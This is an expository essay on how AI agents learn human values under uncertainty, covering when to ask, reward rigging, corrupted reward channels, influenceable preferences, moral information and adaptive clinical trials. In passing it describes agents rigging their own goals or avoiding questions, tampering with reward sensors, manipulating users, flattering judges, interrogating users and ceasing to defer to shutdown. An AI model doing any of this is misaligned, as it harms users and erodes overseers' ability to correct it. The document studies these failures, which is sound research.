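Suppose the garage robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the owner wants to keep the old letters. Throwing them away is worth 1 if the owner doesn't want them and −20 if the owner does, and leaving them is worth 0. Without asking, the robot should leave them, because throwing them away has an expected value of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, the expected value is 0.9, so it should ask as long as the inconvenience to the owner is less than 0.9 on the same scale.

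If the chance were only 1%, throwing the letters away would be worth 0.79 and asking first would be worth 0.99. If asking reduced that value by 0.5, it would no longer be worthwhile, so the robot would throw the letters away, and one owner in a hundred would lose something they wanted. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether −20 accurately measures the loss.

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, used a similar rule for a simulated car. The car asked a question only if the expected improvement in its next action was above a threshold. When it got stuck behind a slower car, for example, it could ask whether the driver would rather slow down or overtake. In a study with 22 people, it asked an average of 8.2 questions, and its average speed differed from the speed people wanted by 7.9%. A car that asked whenever it was very uncertain about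 the value of its best action asked 10.3 questions and was off by 14.7%. It repeated the same question on consecutive steps 8.5 times on average, because it didn't check whether asking would help. A car that asked at random moments was off by 11.3%.

Myers and colleagues assume that people answer immediately, but the owner of the garage may be out until evening. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that will learn the true reward function only later. Until then, the agent has to balance the reward it can expect now against its ability to pursue whichever goal turns out to be right. Throwing the letters away now is worth −1.1, while waiting for the answer is worth 0.9. Meanwhile, the robot can sweep the floor, which is good under every reward function it considers. It can also move the box to the door, because it can always carry the box back. An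 agent that maximizes expected reward may also take actions that are bad under some of the reward functions it considers. For example, it might move a heavy cabinet despite a small chance that the owner wanted it left alone, if moving it back would be easy.

An agent can also ask without using words. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), when a trained assistant was unsure about an object, it moved into its partner's field of view and watched the reaction. One advantage of learning while helping, according to *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), is that the assistant can reduce its uncertainty where it matters for its decisions.

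### When the agent misunderstands the answers

These methods work only if people answer roughly as the agent's model predicts and the agent's questions don't change what people want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasizes that what an agent learns from a person's action depends on everything it assumes about how that person behaves.

Suppose the owner walks past the box of letters and says nothing. If the robot assumes that owners speak up 90% of the time about things they want to keep, the silence lowers the probability that the letters are wanted from 10% to about 1%. With a penalty of 0.5 for asking, the robot will throw them away without asking. If owners speak up only 10% of the time, the probability should have fallen only to about 9%, and the robot should have asked. Because the robot is wrong about how often owners speak up, it doesn't ask the question that could have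 corrected its mistake.

The trained assistants that moved into view also worked less well with people than with their artificial training partners. Ten people scored more with an assistant than alone, but the average joint score was 4.2, compared with 4.6 for an assistant and its training partner. The assistant's own contribution fell from 2.0 with its training partner to 1.3 with people.

Inattention is another problem. Suppose the coffee robot asks ten equally clear questions about speed and the laptop, and seven answers favour the laptop. Its model puts the odds that the person wants to protect the laptop at about 3,000 to 1. But if the person answers at random half the time, the odds should be only about 25 to 1. Random errors make the robot too confident, though more answers will usually lead it to the right conclusion.

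Overlooking the same thing every time is worse. Suppose the short route is 1 unit better for speed but 3 units worse because it passes close to somebody's chair. A person who noticed both would choose it 12% of the time, but one who didn't notice the chair would choose it 73% of the time. The robot would conclude from the second person's answers that they don't mind it passing close to people, and more answers would only make it more confident.

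To deal with this, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, which is 0 if the person ignores that feature. The robot uses the person's earlier demonstrations to work out which features they controlled consistently and which they neglected. It then discards what it had concluded about the neglected features and keeps the rest. A language model judges which features are irrelevant to the task, and the robot assumes their weights are close to 0. The most informative questions are then about the neglected features, and the robot tells the person which features to look at.

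Revising the robot's beliefs in this way led to 13% better results than the standard method after five questions, averaged over 20 simulated cases. The largest improvement in any case was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, both the revised beliefs and the explanations improved what the robot learned, and they worked best together. But the researchers told the robot which features had been neglected, so the study did not test whether it could identify them itself.

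If directing people's attention makes them consider only the distance to a person, their answers reveal nothing about how to balance it against the distance to the laptop. In simulation, adding explanations to the standard method eventually made its results worse. Some participants were also concerned about focusing on one feature. One was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named, and another preferred to balance all the features.

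### When the answers are not enough

Even honest and attentive answers may fit several reward functions. Some differences between these functions are harmless. For example, no comparison can reveal whether the person adds 5 points to every outcome, but this doesn't affect which outcome is best. Other differences matter only when the situation changes. In one of Bıyık and colleagues' studies, robots that had learned only from demonstrations sometimes put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. When the obstacle was closer to the robot than it had been in training, some didn't try to reach the goal.

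*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes a way to act on such incomplete information. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the answers and treat it as the true one. The paper's agent instead considers all the reward functions that fit and chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose two reward functions remain for the coffee robot. For each one, the table shows how much reward each route would lose compared with the best route.

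| Route | Loss if the person wants speed | Loss if the person wants to protect the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 10 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 |
| Long | 10 | 0 |

The robot takes the middle route, although it is not the best under either reward function. Lazzati and Metelli call the worst-case loss of 3 the "uninformativeness" of the answers for this task. The robot can stop asking if the person accepts a loss of 3, but if the limit is 1, it needs more answers or has to give up the guarantee.

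This method needs no prior, but it therefore doesn't account for how likely each reward function is. If the robot were 95% sure that the person wanted speed, the short route would have an expected loss of only 0.5.

The guarantee also requires the true reward function to be among those the agent considers, and it won't be if the designers left out a feature the person cares about. Suppose two routes differ only in how close they pass to a sleeping cat, and the robot's features don't include cats. Every reward function it considers gives the routes the same score, so it expects the person to pick between them at random and sees no value in asking. The person might have a strong preference, but the robot would never learn it, because even if it happened to ask, it would treat the answer as noise.

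A more flexible reward function solves only part of this problem. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) lets the reward be almost any smooth function of the features. In a version of mini-golf, the robot could represent any pattern of preferences among eight targets using only the speed and angle of the shot. But the designers still had to choose those two features, and the robot could not have learned from them that somebody disliked the noise. ReQueST's search for unfamiliar behaviour gives people a better chance to notice what the designers forgot, if the simulation includes the cat and the agent's reward model can represent it.

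## When learning about values misleads or does not pay

According to Good's theorem, a free experiment never lowers an agent's expected utility, as long as the experiment doesn't change the facts or payoffs and the agent knows how to judge the result. Both conditions are harder to meet for values than for facts. Asking people what they want may change what they want, and an agent may choose to ask the people whose wants it expects to satisfy most easily. An agent that is unsure which principles are right may also be unsure how to decide whether finding out is worthwhile.

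### Choosing whom to ask

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child will ask one parent and adopt whichever goal that parent recommends. Banking brings rewards more easily, so a child with the banker's goal gets 10 and a child with the doctor's goal gets 1. The child already knows that the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine. To get the most reward under the goal it ends up with, the child should ask the mother. It learns nothing from her answer, and it has chosen its own goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong (2015) had already pointed out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that updates its values in this way is selecting its future values.

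To define the problem, Armstrong and colleagues use the agent's expected reward function. After a complete history h, the agent gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h), and the weighted average of these functions is

e(h) = Σ over R of P(R | h) R.

A learning process is riggable if the average of e(h) over the possible histories depends on the agent's policy. In the example, this average is the banker's reward function if the child asks the mother and the doctor's if the child asks the father. The process is unriggable if no policy can change the average, whatever has happened so far. The agent's current expectation then equals the average of its later expectations, which is similar to what Skyrms required of an agent's beliefs.

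A process is uninfluenceable if it meets the stricter condition

P(R | h) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where μ is an environment. The environment alone then fixes how probable each reward function is, and the agent's actions can only help it find out which environment it is in. This would be true of the child if the parents always agreed, because asking either of them would reveal the same fact.

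Now suppose the parents' answers are independent, and each parent is equally likely to recommend either career. The process is unriggable, because asking either parent gives an even chance of each goal. But it is influenceable. Take the world where the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine. If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain that banking is right, so banking must be right in that world. If it asks the father instead, the same reasoning implies that medicine is right. Both can't be right, so the child is not simply discovering a fact about its world.

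An influenceable process can go badly wrong even when it is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that reverses the goal, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the colour the agent wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the switch.

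An agent with a riggable process can even make a choice that is certain to be worse by every standard it might adopt. If the child lost 1 point for asking the mother, whichever goal it adopted, it would still ask her, because it would get 9 points instead of 1. Yet by both the banker's standard and the doctor's, it would have done 1 point better by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice, and that for any riggable process, some reassignment of the reward functions would make the agent do so.

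### Refusing to ask

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid, with money one square north of the start, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1, and the researchers counted the mother's answer as the correct one. The standard agent gave the two goals equal weight until it got its first answer, which it then adopted. The counterfactual agent tried to satisfy the goal the mother would have stated, whether or not it had asked her.

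| What the agent knew at the start | What the standard agent did | True reward, standard | True reward, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say banker, father doctor | Visited the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say doctor | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent walked over to hear an answer it already knew, because only hearing it would make banking its goal. In the second, it knew that either parent would say "doctor" and avoided them both. As long as it hadn't asked, the money counted as half right, for an expected reward of 4.9 by its own standard. Asking the father would have reduced that to 0.7, so the agent valued the question at −4.2. Walking accounted for only 0.2 of that loss, and the rest came from replacing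 its goal with one that was harder to satisfy.

The counterfactual agent avoids this because its goal does not depend on what it does. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions. If the agent must maximize the reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence its goal. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent can still write a note, but the note gives it no information about its goal. Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable in this way by choosing a default policy and setting the agent's goal to whatever it would have learned by following that policy.

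However, the designers have to decide a lot beforehand. In the grid, the researchers chose walking to the mother as the default policy, which meant deciding in advance that her answer was the correct one. They also note that a process that people can change while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to rule out rigging have to give up that kind of correction. For a real agent, someone would also have to define what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

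An uninfluenceable agent also relies heavily on its model of how people give evidence about their values. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that such an agent will not learn from a correction it judges uninformative, and that this judgment may be mistaken if its model is wrong. The robot that misread the garage owner's silence made this kind of mistake.

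### When the evidence is corrupt

Even if the agent can't change the true reward function, it may be able to reach places where the evidence about that function is false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives the example of a house robot that stands in the shower, where the water short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot might suspect that the reading is wrong, but that alone doesn't help it.

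Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.3 when it bakes a cake. These readings may be accurate, but the sensor could also be distorting them so that each true reward is 1 minus the reading, which would make the shower worth 0 and baking worth 0.7. Whatever the robot does, its true rewards in these two possible worlds add up to 1 on every step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* uses this pairing to prove that, if any kind of corruption is possible, no policy can have a worst-case regret less than half that of the worst policy.

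The paper then makes the problem easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, ruling out traps, and ensuring that many states have a high true reward. A Bayesian agent that tries to maximize the true reward, treating its readings only as evidence, can still do almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, its average regret can be 0.9 per step. This happens because the agent receives evidence about a state only while it is in that state. After exploring, it settles on the state whose reading best suggests a high true reward, and if that reading is false, nothing it observes elsewhere will contradict it.

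The agent does much better if it can learn about a state without being there, for example if a supervisor tells a robot in the kitchen how good or bad it would be for the robot to be in the shower. The paper calls this decoupled feedback. If at most q states corrupt the evidence, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can assess either from one state known not to corrupt the evidence or from more than 2q different states. With one corrupt state, three states are enough, because at least two of them will give the right answer. If the agent can learn the reward of every state this way, its average regret tends to 0. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that the incentive to corrupt the reward falls drastically if the agent can check the reward against several sources.

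The majority vote works because the error depends on where the agent is when it receives the evidence. But a supervisor who was mistaken about showers would give the same wrong answer in the kitchen, the hall and the garden, and the robot would have good reason, under its own model, to trust the three matching answers. The proof also assumes that the agent can always return from wherever it goes to collect evidence.

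### When people change their minds

The work discussed so far assumes that there is a right answer about what people want, even if the agent can avoid or misread it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's state of mind determines how they evaluate what the agent does, and the agent's actions can change that state of mind.

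In their main example, an agent can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob assigns a reward of −100 to being shown them. Afterwards he is a conspiracy theorist and assigns it a reward of +100. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0, and the agent adds up the rewards Bob assigns at each step, given his state of mind at the time. Ten steps of conspiracy theories are then worth −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the agent converts him. It has predicted Bob's evaluations correctly at every step, and better data about his preferences would not have changed its choice.

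Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluations should count.

| Whose evaluations count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The agent makes the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | The agent can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | The agent holds the person to views they might have outgrown |
| The person as they would have developed without the agent | The agent gives up on improving that development, and can still push them away from it |
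| The person at each moment, but the agent must leave their development unchanged | Often the agent can do little or nothing |
| The person now, one step ahead | The agent ignores later harm |
| One state of mind that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the agent may still change the person |
| Every state of mind the person could reach | Often the agent can do nothing |

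Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks use something like the first of these rules. The usual way of training language models on human comparisons is closer to the second, because people judge each response after reading it. Such training can reward a model for flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

Relying on the person's original wishes can also lead the agent to change those wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant encourages him until he becomes one, he will hate it. An agent that counts only his original ambition will keep encouraging him anyway, so he will stay unhappy.

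No planning horizon is reliably safe, either. In Bob's case, influence brings the agent no benefit until the third step, so an agent that looked only two steps ahead would have no reason to use it. But clickbait gets more clicks at once and later makes people lose trust in the recommendations, so an agent has to look further ahead to see why it should avoid it.

### Is any influence legitimate?

It would be too strict to forbid all influence. People use teachers and therapists partly in order to change how they think, and they may want the same from an AI tutor. Carroll and colleagues propose a test that allows for this. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

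EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every state of mind θ,

where EU_θ is the total reward that the person would expect if they judged everything from that state of mind. An agent may then influence someone as long as no version of them would have preferred it to do nothing. If several policies pass, it picks one that no other policy improves on for some version without making it worse for another.

Bob's agent fails this test because his original self objects, but many kinds of influence that people accept would fail it too. If the same numbers described a boy who hates piano lessons but would come to love them, many parents would send him to the lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure may not be enough to identify the right rule, and that people's intuitions depend on the story behind the numbers. An agent could therefore know how every version of a person would judge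 every outcome and still not know which rule to follow.

Influence that every version of the person would welcome is therefore legitimate on any reasonable view. For other kinds of influence, somebody has to make a value judgement about which changes of mind are improvements, and an agent can't get that judgement just by recording more preferences. The test also compares the agent's policy with inaction, and it isn't always clear what inaction would be, since a recommender, for example, has to show its users something.

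This matters for questions as well as recommendations. If the garage robot asks the owner about the old letters, the owner may reread them and decide to keep them after all. The robot would be wrong to treat the answer only as a report of what the owner wanted before it asked. But the owner might reasonably consider the new preference better informed and be glad that the robot asked.

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni give a formal reason for optimism about this kind of reflection. They extend a standard decision theory to agents that can refine their values, and prove that under broad conditions, pausing to do so has strictly positive expected utility. They also show that when one party to a conflict refines its values, a game in which one side's gain was the other's loss can become one in which both can gain. Their result is about agents refining their own values,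 so it doesn't show that an agent may refine somebody else's.

### The case for moral inquiry

An agent that can trust the answers still has to decide how much they are worth. Suppose a charity could do 100 units of good by spending its whole budget on treating sick people. Spending it on better conditions for farm animals instead would do 1,000 units if the animals' suffering matters a great deal, and none if it doesn't matter at all. The charity thinks there is a 5% chance that the suffering matters a great deal, so the animal project has an expected value of 50 units, and without further inquiry the charity should treat the sick people.

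If the charity could find out which view was correct, it would have a 5% chance of changing its decision and doing 900 more units of good, so the information is worth 0.05 × 900 = 45 units. This would raise the expected value of the whole budget from 100 to 145, so the charity should be willing to spend up to 45/145, or about 31%, of its budget on finding out. These numbers are invented, and no real inquiry would settle such a question for certain, but they illustrate how a moral view the agent considers improbable can justify a lot of research if the stakes are high enough.

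The value of moral information is the value of information from earlier, applied to a moral question instead of a factual one. The philosopher Jeffrey Russell notes that William MacAskill argued for it in a 2014 thesis, assuming that an agent should maximize expected "choiceworthiness". Expected choiceworthiness is the average of how good an act is according to each moral theory, weighted by the theory's probability. Russell denies that the argument works for every kind of moral uncertainty, and gives a case in which the agent is unsure how to treat risk.

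### Rita and the oracle

In Russell's example, Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or trade it for a gamble worth 96 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. She gives probability 1/2 to each of two theories of choice, ordinary expected utility and a risk-averse theory. The risk-averse theory starts with the value of the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. The gamble is worth 48 on the ordinary theory and 0 + (1/2)² × 96 = 24 on the risk-averse one. Keeping the sticker is worth 32 on both.

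An oracle offers to tell Rita, for free, which theory is correct. If it is expected utility, she will gamble, and if it is the risk-averse theory, she will pass. Asking therefore gives her a 1/4 chance of 96, a 1/4 chance of 0 and a 1/2 chance of 32. On the ordinary theory this is worth 40. On the risk-averse theory it is worth

0 + (3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64 = 22.

| | Expected utility | Risk-averse theory | Average of the two | Russell's repair |
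|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Both theories rank asking below gambling. The ordinary theory does so because the oracle might send Rita away from the better option, and the risk-averse theory does so because asking adds another element of chance to a gamble she shouldn't take anyway. Averaging the two theories doesn't help, since asking then comes last. Russell points out that no other method helps either if it prefers one act to another whenever all the theories do.

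Good's theorem doesn't cover Rita, because she isn't certain to maximize expected utility, even if expected utility theory is correct. She thinks she might learn from the oracle that the theory is wrong, and she would then stop following it.

Russell fixes this by using each theory to evaluate only the cases in which that theory is correct. If expected utility is correct, asking leads Rita to gamble, which is worth 48 on that theory. If the risk-averse theory is correct, asking leads her to pass, which is worth 32 on that theory. The average is 40, so she should ask. This method always works, by the argument that proves Good's theorem, with theories in place of test results.

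The charity's earlier calculation implicitly relied on this repair. On the view that animals don't matter, finding out and then acting is worth only 95, because there is a 5% chance that the charity would waste its budget on animals. On the view that they do matter, it is worth 145. The average, weighted by the probability of each view, is 97.5, which is less than the 100 from treating sick people without finding out first. To get 145 instead of 97.5, the charity has to ignore what each view implies about cases in which that view is false. This seems reasonable, since the charity has no reason to be guided by a view it has learned is wrong.

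### Two kinds of information in conflict

The repair has a surprising drawback, which Russell illustrates with another gambler, Rico. Like Rita, Rico is unsure whether expected utility or the risk-averse theory is correct, and he uses the repaired method. He can pass and keep 23, or accept a gamble whose payoff depends on two coins and on which theory is right. If expected utility is right, the gamble pays 23 however the coins land. If the risk-averse theory is right, it pays 32 when the first coin lands tails, and either 96 or 0, depending on the second coin, when the first lands heads.

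Before either toss, the gamble is worth 23 on the ordinary theory and 22 on the risk-averse one. Passing is worth 23 on both, so Rico should pass. If he can see the first coin before he chooses, the gamble is worth 24 on the risk-averse theory after heads and 32 after tails. On the ordinary theory it is still worth 23 either way, so he should gamble whatever he sees. He knows this in advance, so he should refuse to look, even though looking is free, because it would lead him to accept a gamble that he now thinks is worse than passing.

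If Rico gives any weight at all to the theory that risk aversion is rational, then always valuing information about which theory is right commits him to sometimes avoiding factual information. Russell considers several responses and says he doesn't know which is correct. Moral information may not always be worth having, or it may take precedence over factual information while the right theory of choice is in doubt. Or the conflict may weaken the case for always valuing either kind of information, and so make it more acceptable for a theory to allow avoiding information sometimes.

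The conflict arises only from theories, such as the risk-averse one, on which it can be rational to refuse free facts. Russell notes that an agent can consistently value both kinds of information if it is unsure only about how good various outcomes are and treats risk in the ordinary way under every view. The charity is in this position, so it can investigate animal suffering and how well its projects work without ever having to refuse a free answer.

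A designer could therefore avoid the problem by building an agent that is certain of expected utility, but that agent could never learn that this was a mistake. If the agent is unsure about the repair itself, Russell's framework provides no higher rule for choosing between methods of combining theories. The right action then depends on which method is correct, and the agent may have no way of knowing that.

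### Reasons to study people too closely

If moral information is valuable, an agent has a strong incentive to get it. In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky imagines an agent for which the value of eating cake depends on whether Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy. This agent has a reason to research political history. An agent whose utility function depends on what people want has a reason to research people.

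Making the learning process uninfluenceable doesn't remove this reason. It stops the agent from trying to change the answer, but *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the agent may still seek more information to find it. Designers often want this, but the paper gives the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The counterfactual method has the same weakness, because an agent that wants to know what the mother would have said could ask her, read her diary or threaten her.

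Suppose a polite question would be worth 4 units to an agent, and an interrogation, which gives more reliable answers, would be worth 10. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that people mind being interrogated, in which case the interrogation does 40 units of harm. It calculates the net value of interrogation as 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 6, so it prefers interrogation to the polite question. If people do mind, the true value is −30. Wide uncertainty about values makes the problem worse because it raises the value of the answers and leaves the agent unsure how much harm it does to get them.

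The agent could do better by first asking whether people mind. If it can rely on the answer and asking has no downside, it will interrogate them 90% of the time and ask politely otherwise, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. An agent that plans its questions in sequence therefore has a reason of its own to ask permission. But this holds only if the agent considers that people might mind and believes them when they say they do.

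Another proposal is to build an AI that stays unsure which moral theory is correct. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Bogosian argues for this because such agents typically avoid anything that would be extremely bad under a theory that might be true. This would protect people from interrogation if the agent took seriously a theory under which interrogation was terrible. It would help less with milder intrusions, such as constant surveillance, which might not be extremely bad under any theory the agent considered.

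It may also be hard to keep an agent uncertain about its aim, because the uncertainty gives it a reason to learn more. Some researchers hoped that an AI would let people switch it off if it believed they knew more than it did about what it should aim for. *Problem of fully updated deference* objects that the AI would do even better to learn its aim by observing people. Once it had learned all it could, it would have no further reason to defer to them.

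Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as part of a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and CHAI, an AI alignment group at the University of California, Berkeley. Its opening dialogue features an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Like the robot whose reward functions left out the cat, this AI would have no reason to ask whether people want paperclips at all, so it could keep asking questions without discovering that nobody does.

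If learning about values causes trouble, the user could turn it off. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests changing the update process so that it always returns the reward function the agent already has. The agent then has nothing more to learn about its goal, so it has no reason to interrogate anyone about it. But it will keep any mistakes in that reward function, and somebody has to notice that learning is causing trouble and make the change before the agent has done serious harm.

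Designers could also rule out certain methods of inquiry in advance, however valuable the agent expects the answers to be. A fixed limit like this works like the harm budgets and shields described earlier, and it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned about people's wishes. But the designers would have to decide which intrusions are unacceptable, and if their list was wrong, the agent could not correct it by asking.

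## Experiments whose costs fall on others

Doctors had to decide which experiments on people are acceptable long before anyone worried about an AI agent interrogating its user. In most of the earlier examples, the agent that ran an experiment also bore the loss, such as lost reward or a wrecked pump. In a clinical trial, the patients take the risk, and most of the benefit goes to people who fall ill later.

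William R. Thompson framed his 1933 sampling rule as a way of choosing between two treatments. In a conventional trial, each patient is equally likely to get either one, so about half get the worse treatment however clear the results become. Thompson suggested assigning more patients to whichever treatment looked better so far. According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023), this seems to have been the first adaptive trial design proposed.

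### Equipoise

A doctor who lets chance decide a patient's treatment seems to neglect the duty to do what is best for that patient. The usual defence is that nobody yet knows which treatment is best, a state Benjamin Freedman called equipoise in 1987. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, reports two versions of Freedman's idea. Basic equipoise is uncertainty about which treatment is better. Clinical equipoise is a lack of consensus among medical experts, and it can justify continuing a trial even when the treating doctors have come to prefer one treatment.

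Suppose the first ten results raise a doctor's probability that treatment A is better from 50% to 80%. If equipoise depends on that doctor's own beliefs, it has already ended. Under clinical equipoise, which depends on disagreement among experts, the trial can continue until the evidence is strong enough to settle that disagreement. This gives the trial time to produce convincing results, but it means that some doctors randomize patients against their own judgement.

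With adaptive randomization, fewer patients get the treatment that is doing worse, but *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* points out that doctors still assign some patients to the apparently inferior treatment. If it is wrong to do this to a patient knowingly, it is still wrong when it is done to fewer patients.

### The ECMO trials

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a simplified heart-lung machine to draw blood out of the body, add oxygen and return it, so that damaged lungs can rest. In the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan were using it on newborns who they estimated had at least an 80% chance of dying with standard care. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) write in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* that they felt compelled to run a randomized trial, but were reluctant to withhold a lifesaving treatment from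 half the infants.

They chose an adaptive rule that works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. For each infant, the doctors draw a ball, give that treatment and put the ball back. If the infant survives, they add a ball for the same treatment, and if the infant dies, they add one for the other.

The first infant got ECMO and survived, and the second got standard care and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one standard ball. The next eight infants all drew ECMO and survived, a run of draws that had a 27% chance of happening given that each infant lived. The doctors then stopped randomizing, as planned, and gave ECMO to two more infants, who also survived. (Three of the eleven ECMO infants died later.)

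Bartlett and colleagues concluded that they had proved ECMO improved survival, but only one infant had received standard care, and critics noted that this infant was the sickest in the trial. The conclusion therefore rested almost entirely on the belief that most of the others would have died with standard care. Bartlett and colleagues conceded that it would have been better to start with two or three balls for each treatment.

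In Boston, Ware and his medical colleagues thought the evidence was too weak to justify routine use of ECMO. Their records showed that 11 of 13 infants with the severe form of the disease had died with standard care in 1982 and 1983. They planned to randomize infants equally between the two treatments until four had died on one treatment, and then give all later infants the other.

| Trial | Survived with ECMO | Survived with standard care |
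|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 11 of 11 | 0 of 1 |
| Boston, while randomizing | 9 of 9 | 6 of 10 |
| Boston, after the fourth death | 19 of 20 | none treated |

Some colleagues argued that randomization in Boston should have continued, since a standard test on the first 19 infants gave a p-value of 0.054, narrowly missing the usual threshold of 0.05. Ware answered with a Bayesian calculation that started with equal probabilities that ECMO was better, worse or no different. After the 19 results, the probability was 89% that it was better and 1% that it was worse. Ware thought further randomization would be difficult to defend ethically.

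The statistician Donald Berry made the opposite objection in a comment published with Ware's paper. Four infants given standard care in the Boston trial died. He argued that giving any infant standard care for the sake of the comparison was unethical, because the evidence for ECMO was already ample before the trial.

The strongest evidence against Berry is that six of the ten infants on standard care survived. If the true death rate had been 80%, the chance of at least six surviving would have been less than 1%. The death rate in the old records was apparently too high, at least for infants like those in Boston, and the doctors found this out only by giving some infants standard care at the same time. Berry replied that the Michigan infants had generally been sicker, so the records might still have been accurate for them.

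The dispute led British doctors to run a third trial. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) attributes the continuing controversy over ECMO to differing interpretations of the earlier evidence. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* reports that a later review pooled four newborn trials and found that 77% of infants survived with ECMO and 44% with standard care. The Michigan doctors were therefore right that ECMO saved lives, but survival with standard care was much higher than the 10% they had expected. The critic Robert Truog, quoted in *The Parachute Problem*, added that the trials' results applied only to a form of the treatment that was already obsolete.

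### What adaptive trials can and cannot spare patients

According to Robertson and colleagues, the controversy was the main reason doctors rarely used adaptive randomization for the next 20 years. They argue that critics often blame the whole class of methods for the faults of one urn rule.

Other adaptive rules can end up giving more patients the worse treatment. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials with 200 patients in which one treatment worked 25% of the time and the other 35%. Thompson sampling had a 14% chance of giving the worse treatment to over 20 more patients than the better one, compared with 7% for tossing a coin. An early run of bad luck can make the better treatment look worse, and then few patients get it. Even so, Thompson sampling produced more successes on average. When the better treatment worked 45% of the time, Thompson sampling was also less likely than a coin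 to produce such a large imbalance towards the worse treatment.

Learning as much as possible from a clinical trial can conflict with treating its patients well. If two treatments work 90% and 60% of the time, the allocation that gives a standard test the most power to detect the difference puts 62% of patients on the worse treatment, because its results vary more and so need more data. Robertson and colleagues describe an alternative that fixes the test's power and minimizes the number of treatment failures. This would put about 55% of patients on the better treatment, but the trial would need more patients in total. Under either allocation, doctors would have to estimate the success rates during the trial.

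### Experiments on users

Online companies can experiment on far more people than a hospital can. For one week in January 2012, researchers changed what 689,003 Facebook users saw in their news feeds, showing one group fewer posts with positive words and another group fewer posts with negative words. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words themselves, a difference of about one word in a thousand.

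The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Many critics disagreed because users did not know about the experiment and could not refuse. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out. A defender could argue that Facebook was already choosing which posts to show, and that changing the selection for everybody without measuring the effect would have been no kinder. This is a fair point about the size of the harm, but it does not answer the complaint about consent. A tiny average effect could also hide a larger one on a few vulnerable people.

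Somebody designed that experiment, and a review board could have read the plan. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) discuss systems that choose their own experiments. A bandit algorithm that selects headlines or driving routes may start a new comparison whenever its estimates change. Bird and colleagues warn that companies are trying such systems on a massive scale, and that the questions they raise are urgent because transport and healthcare may come to depend on these systems.

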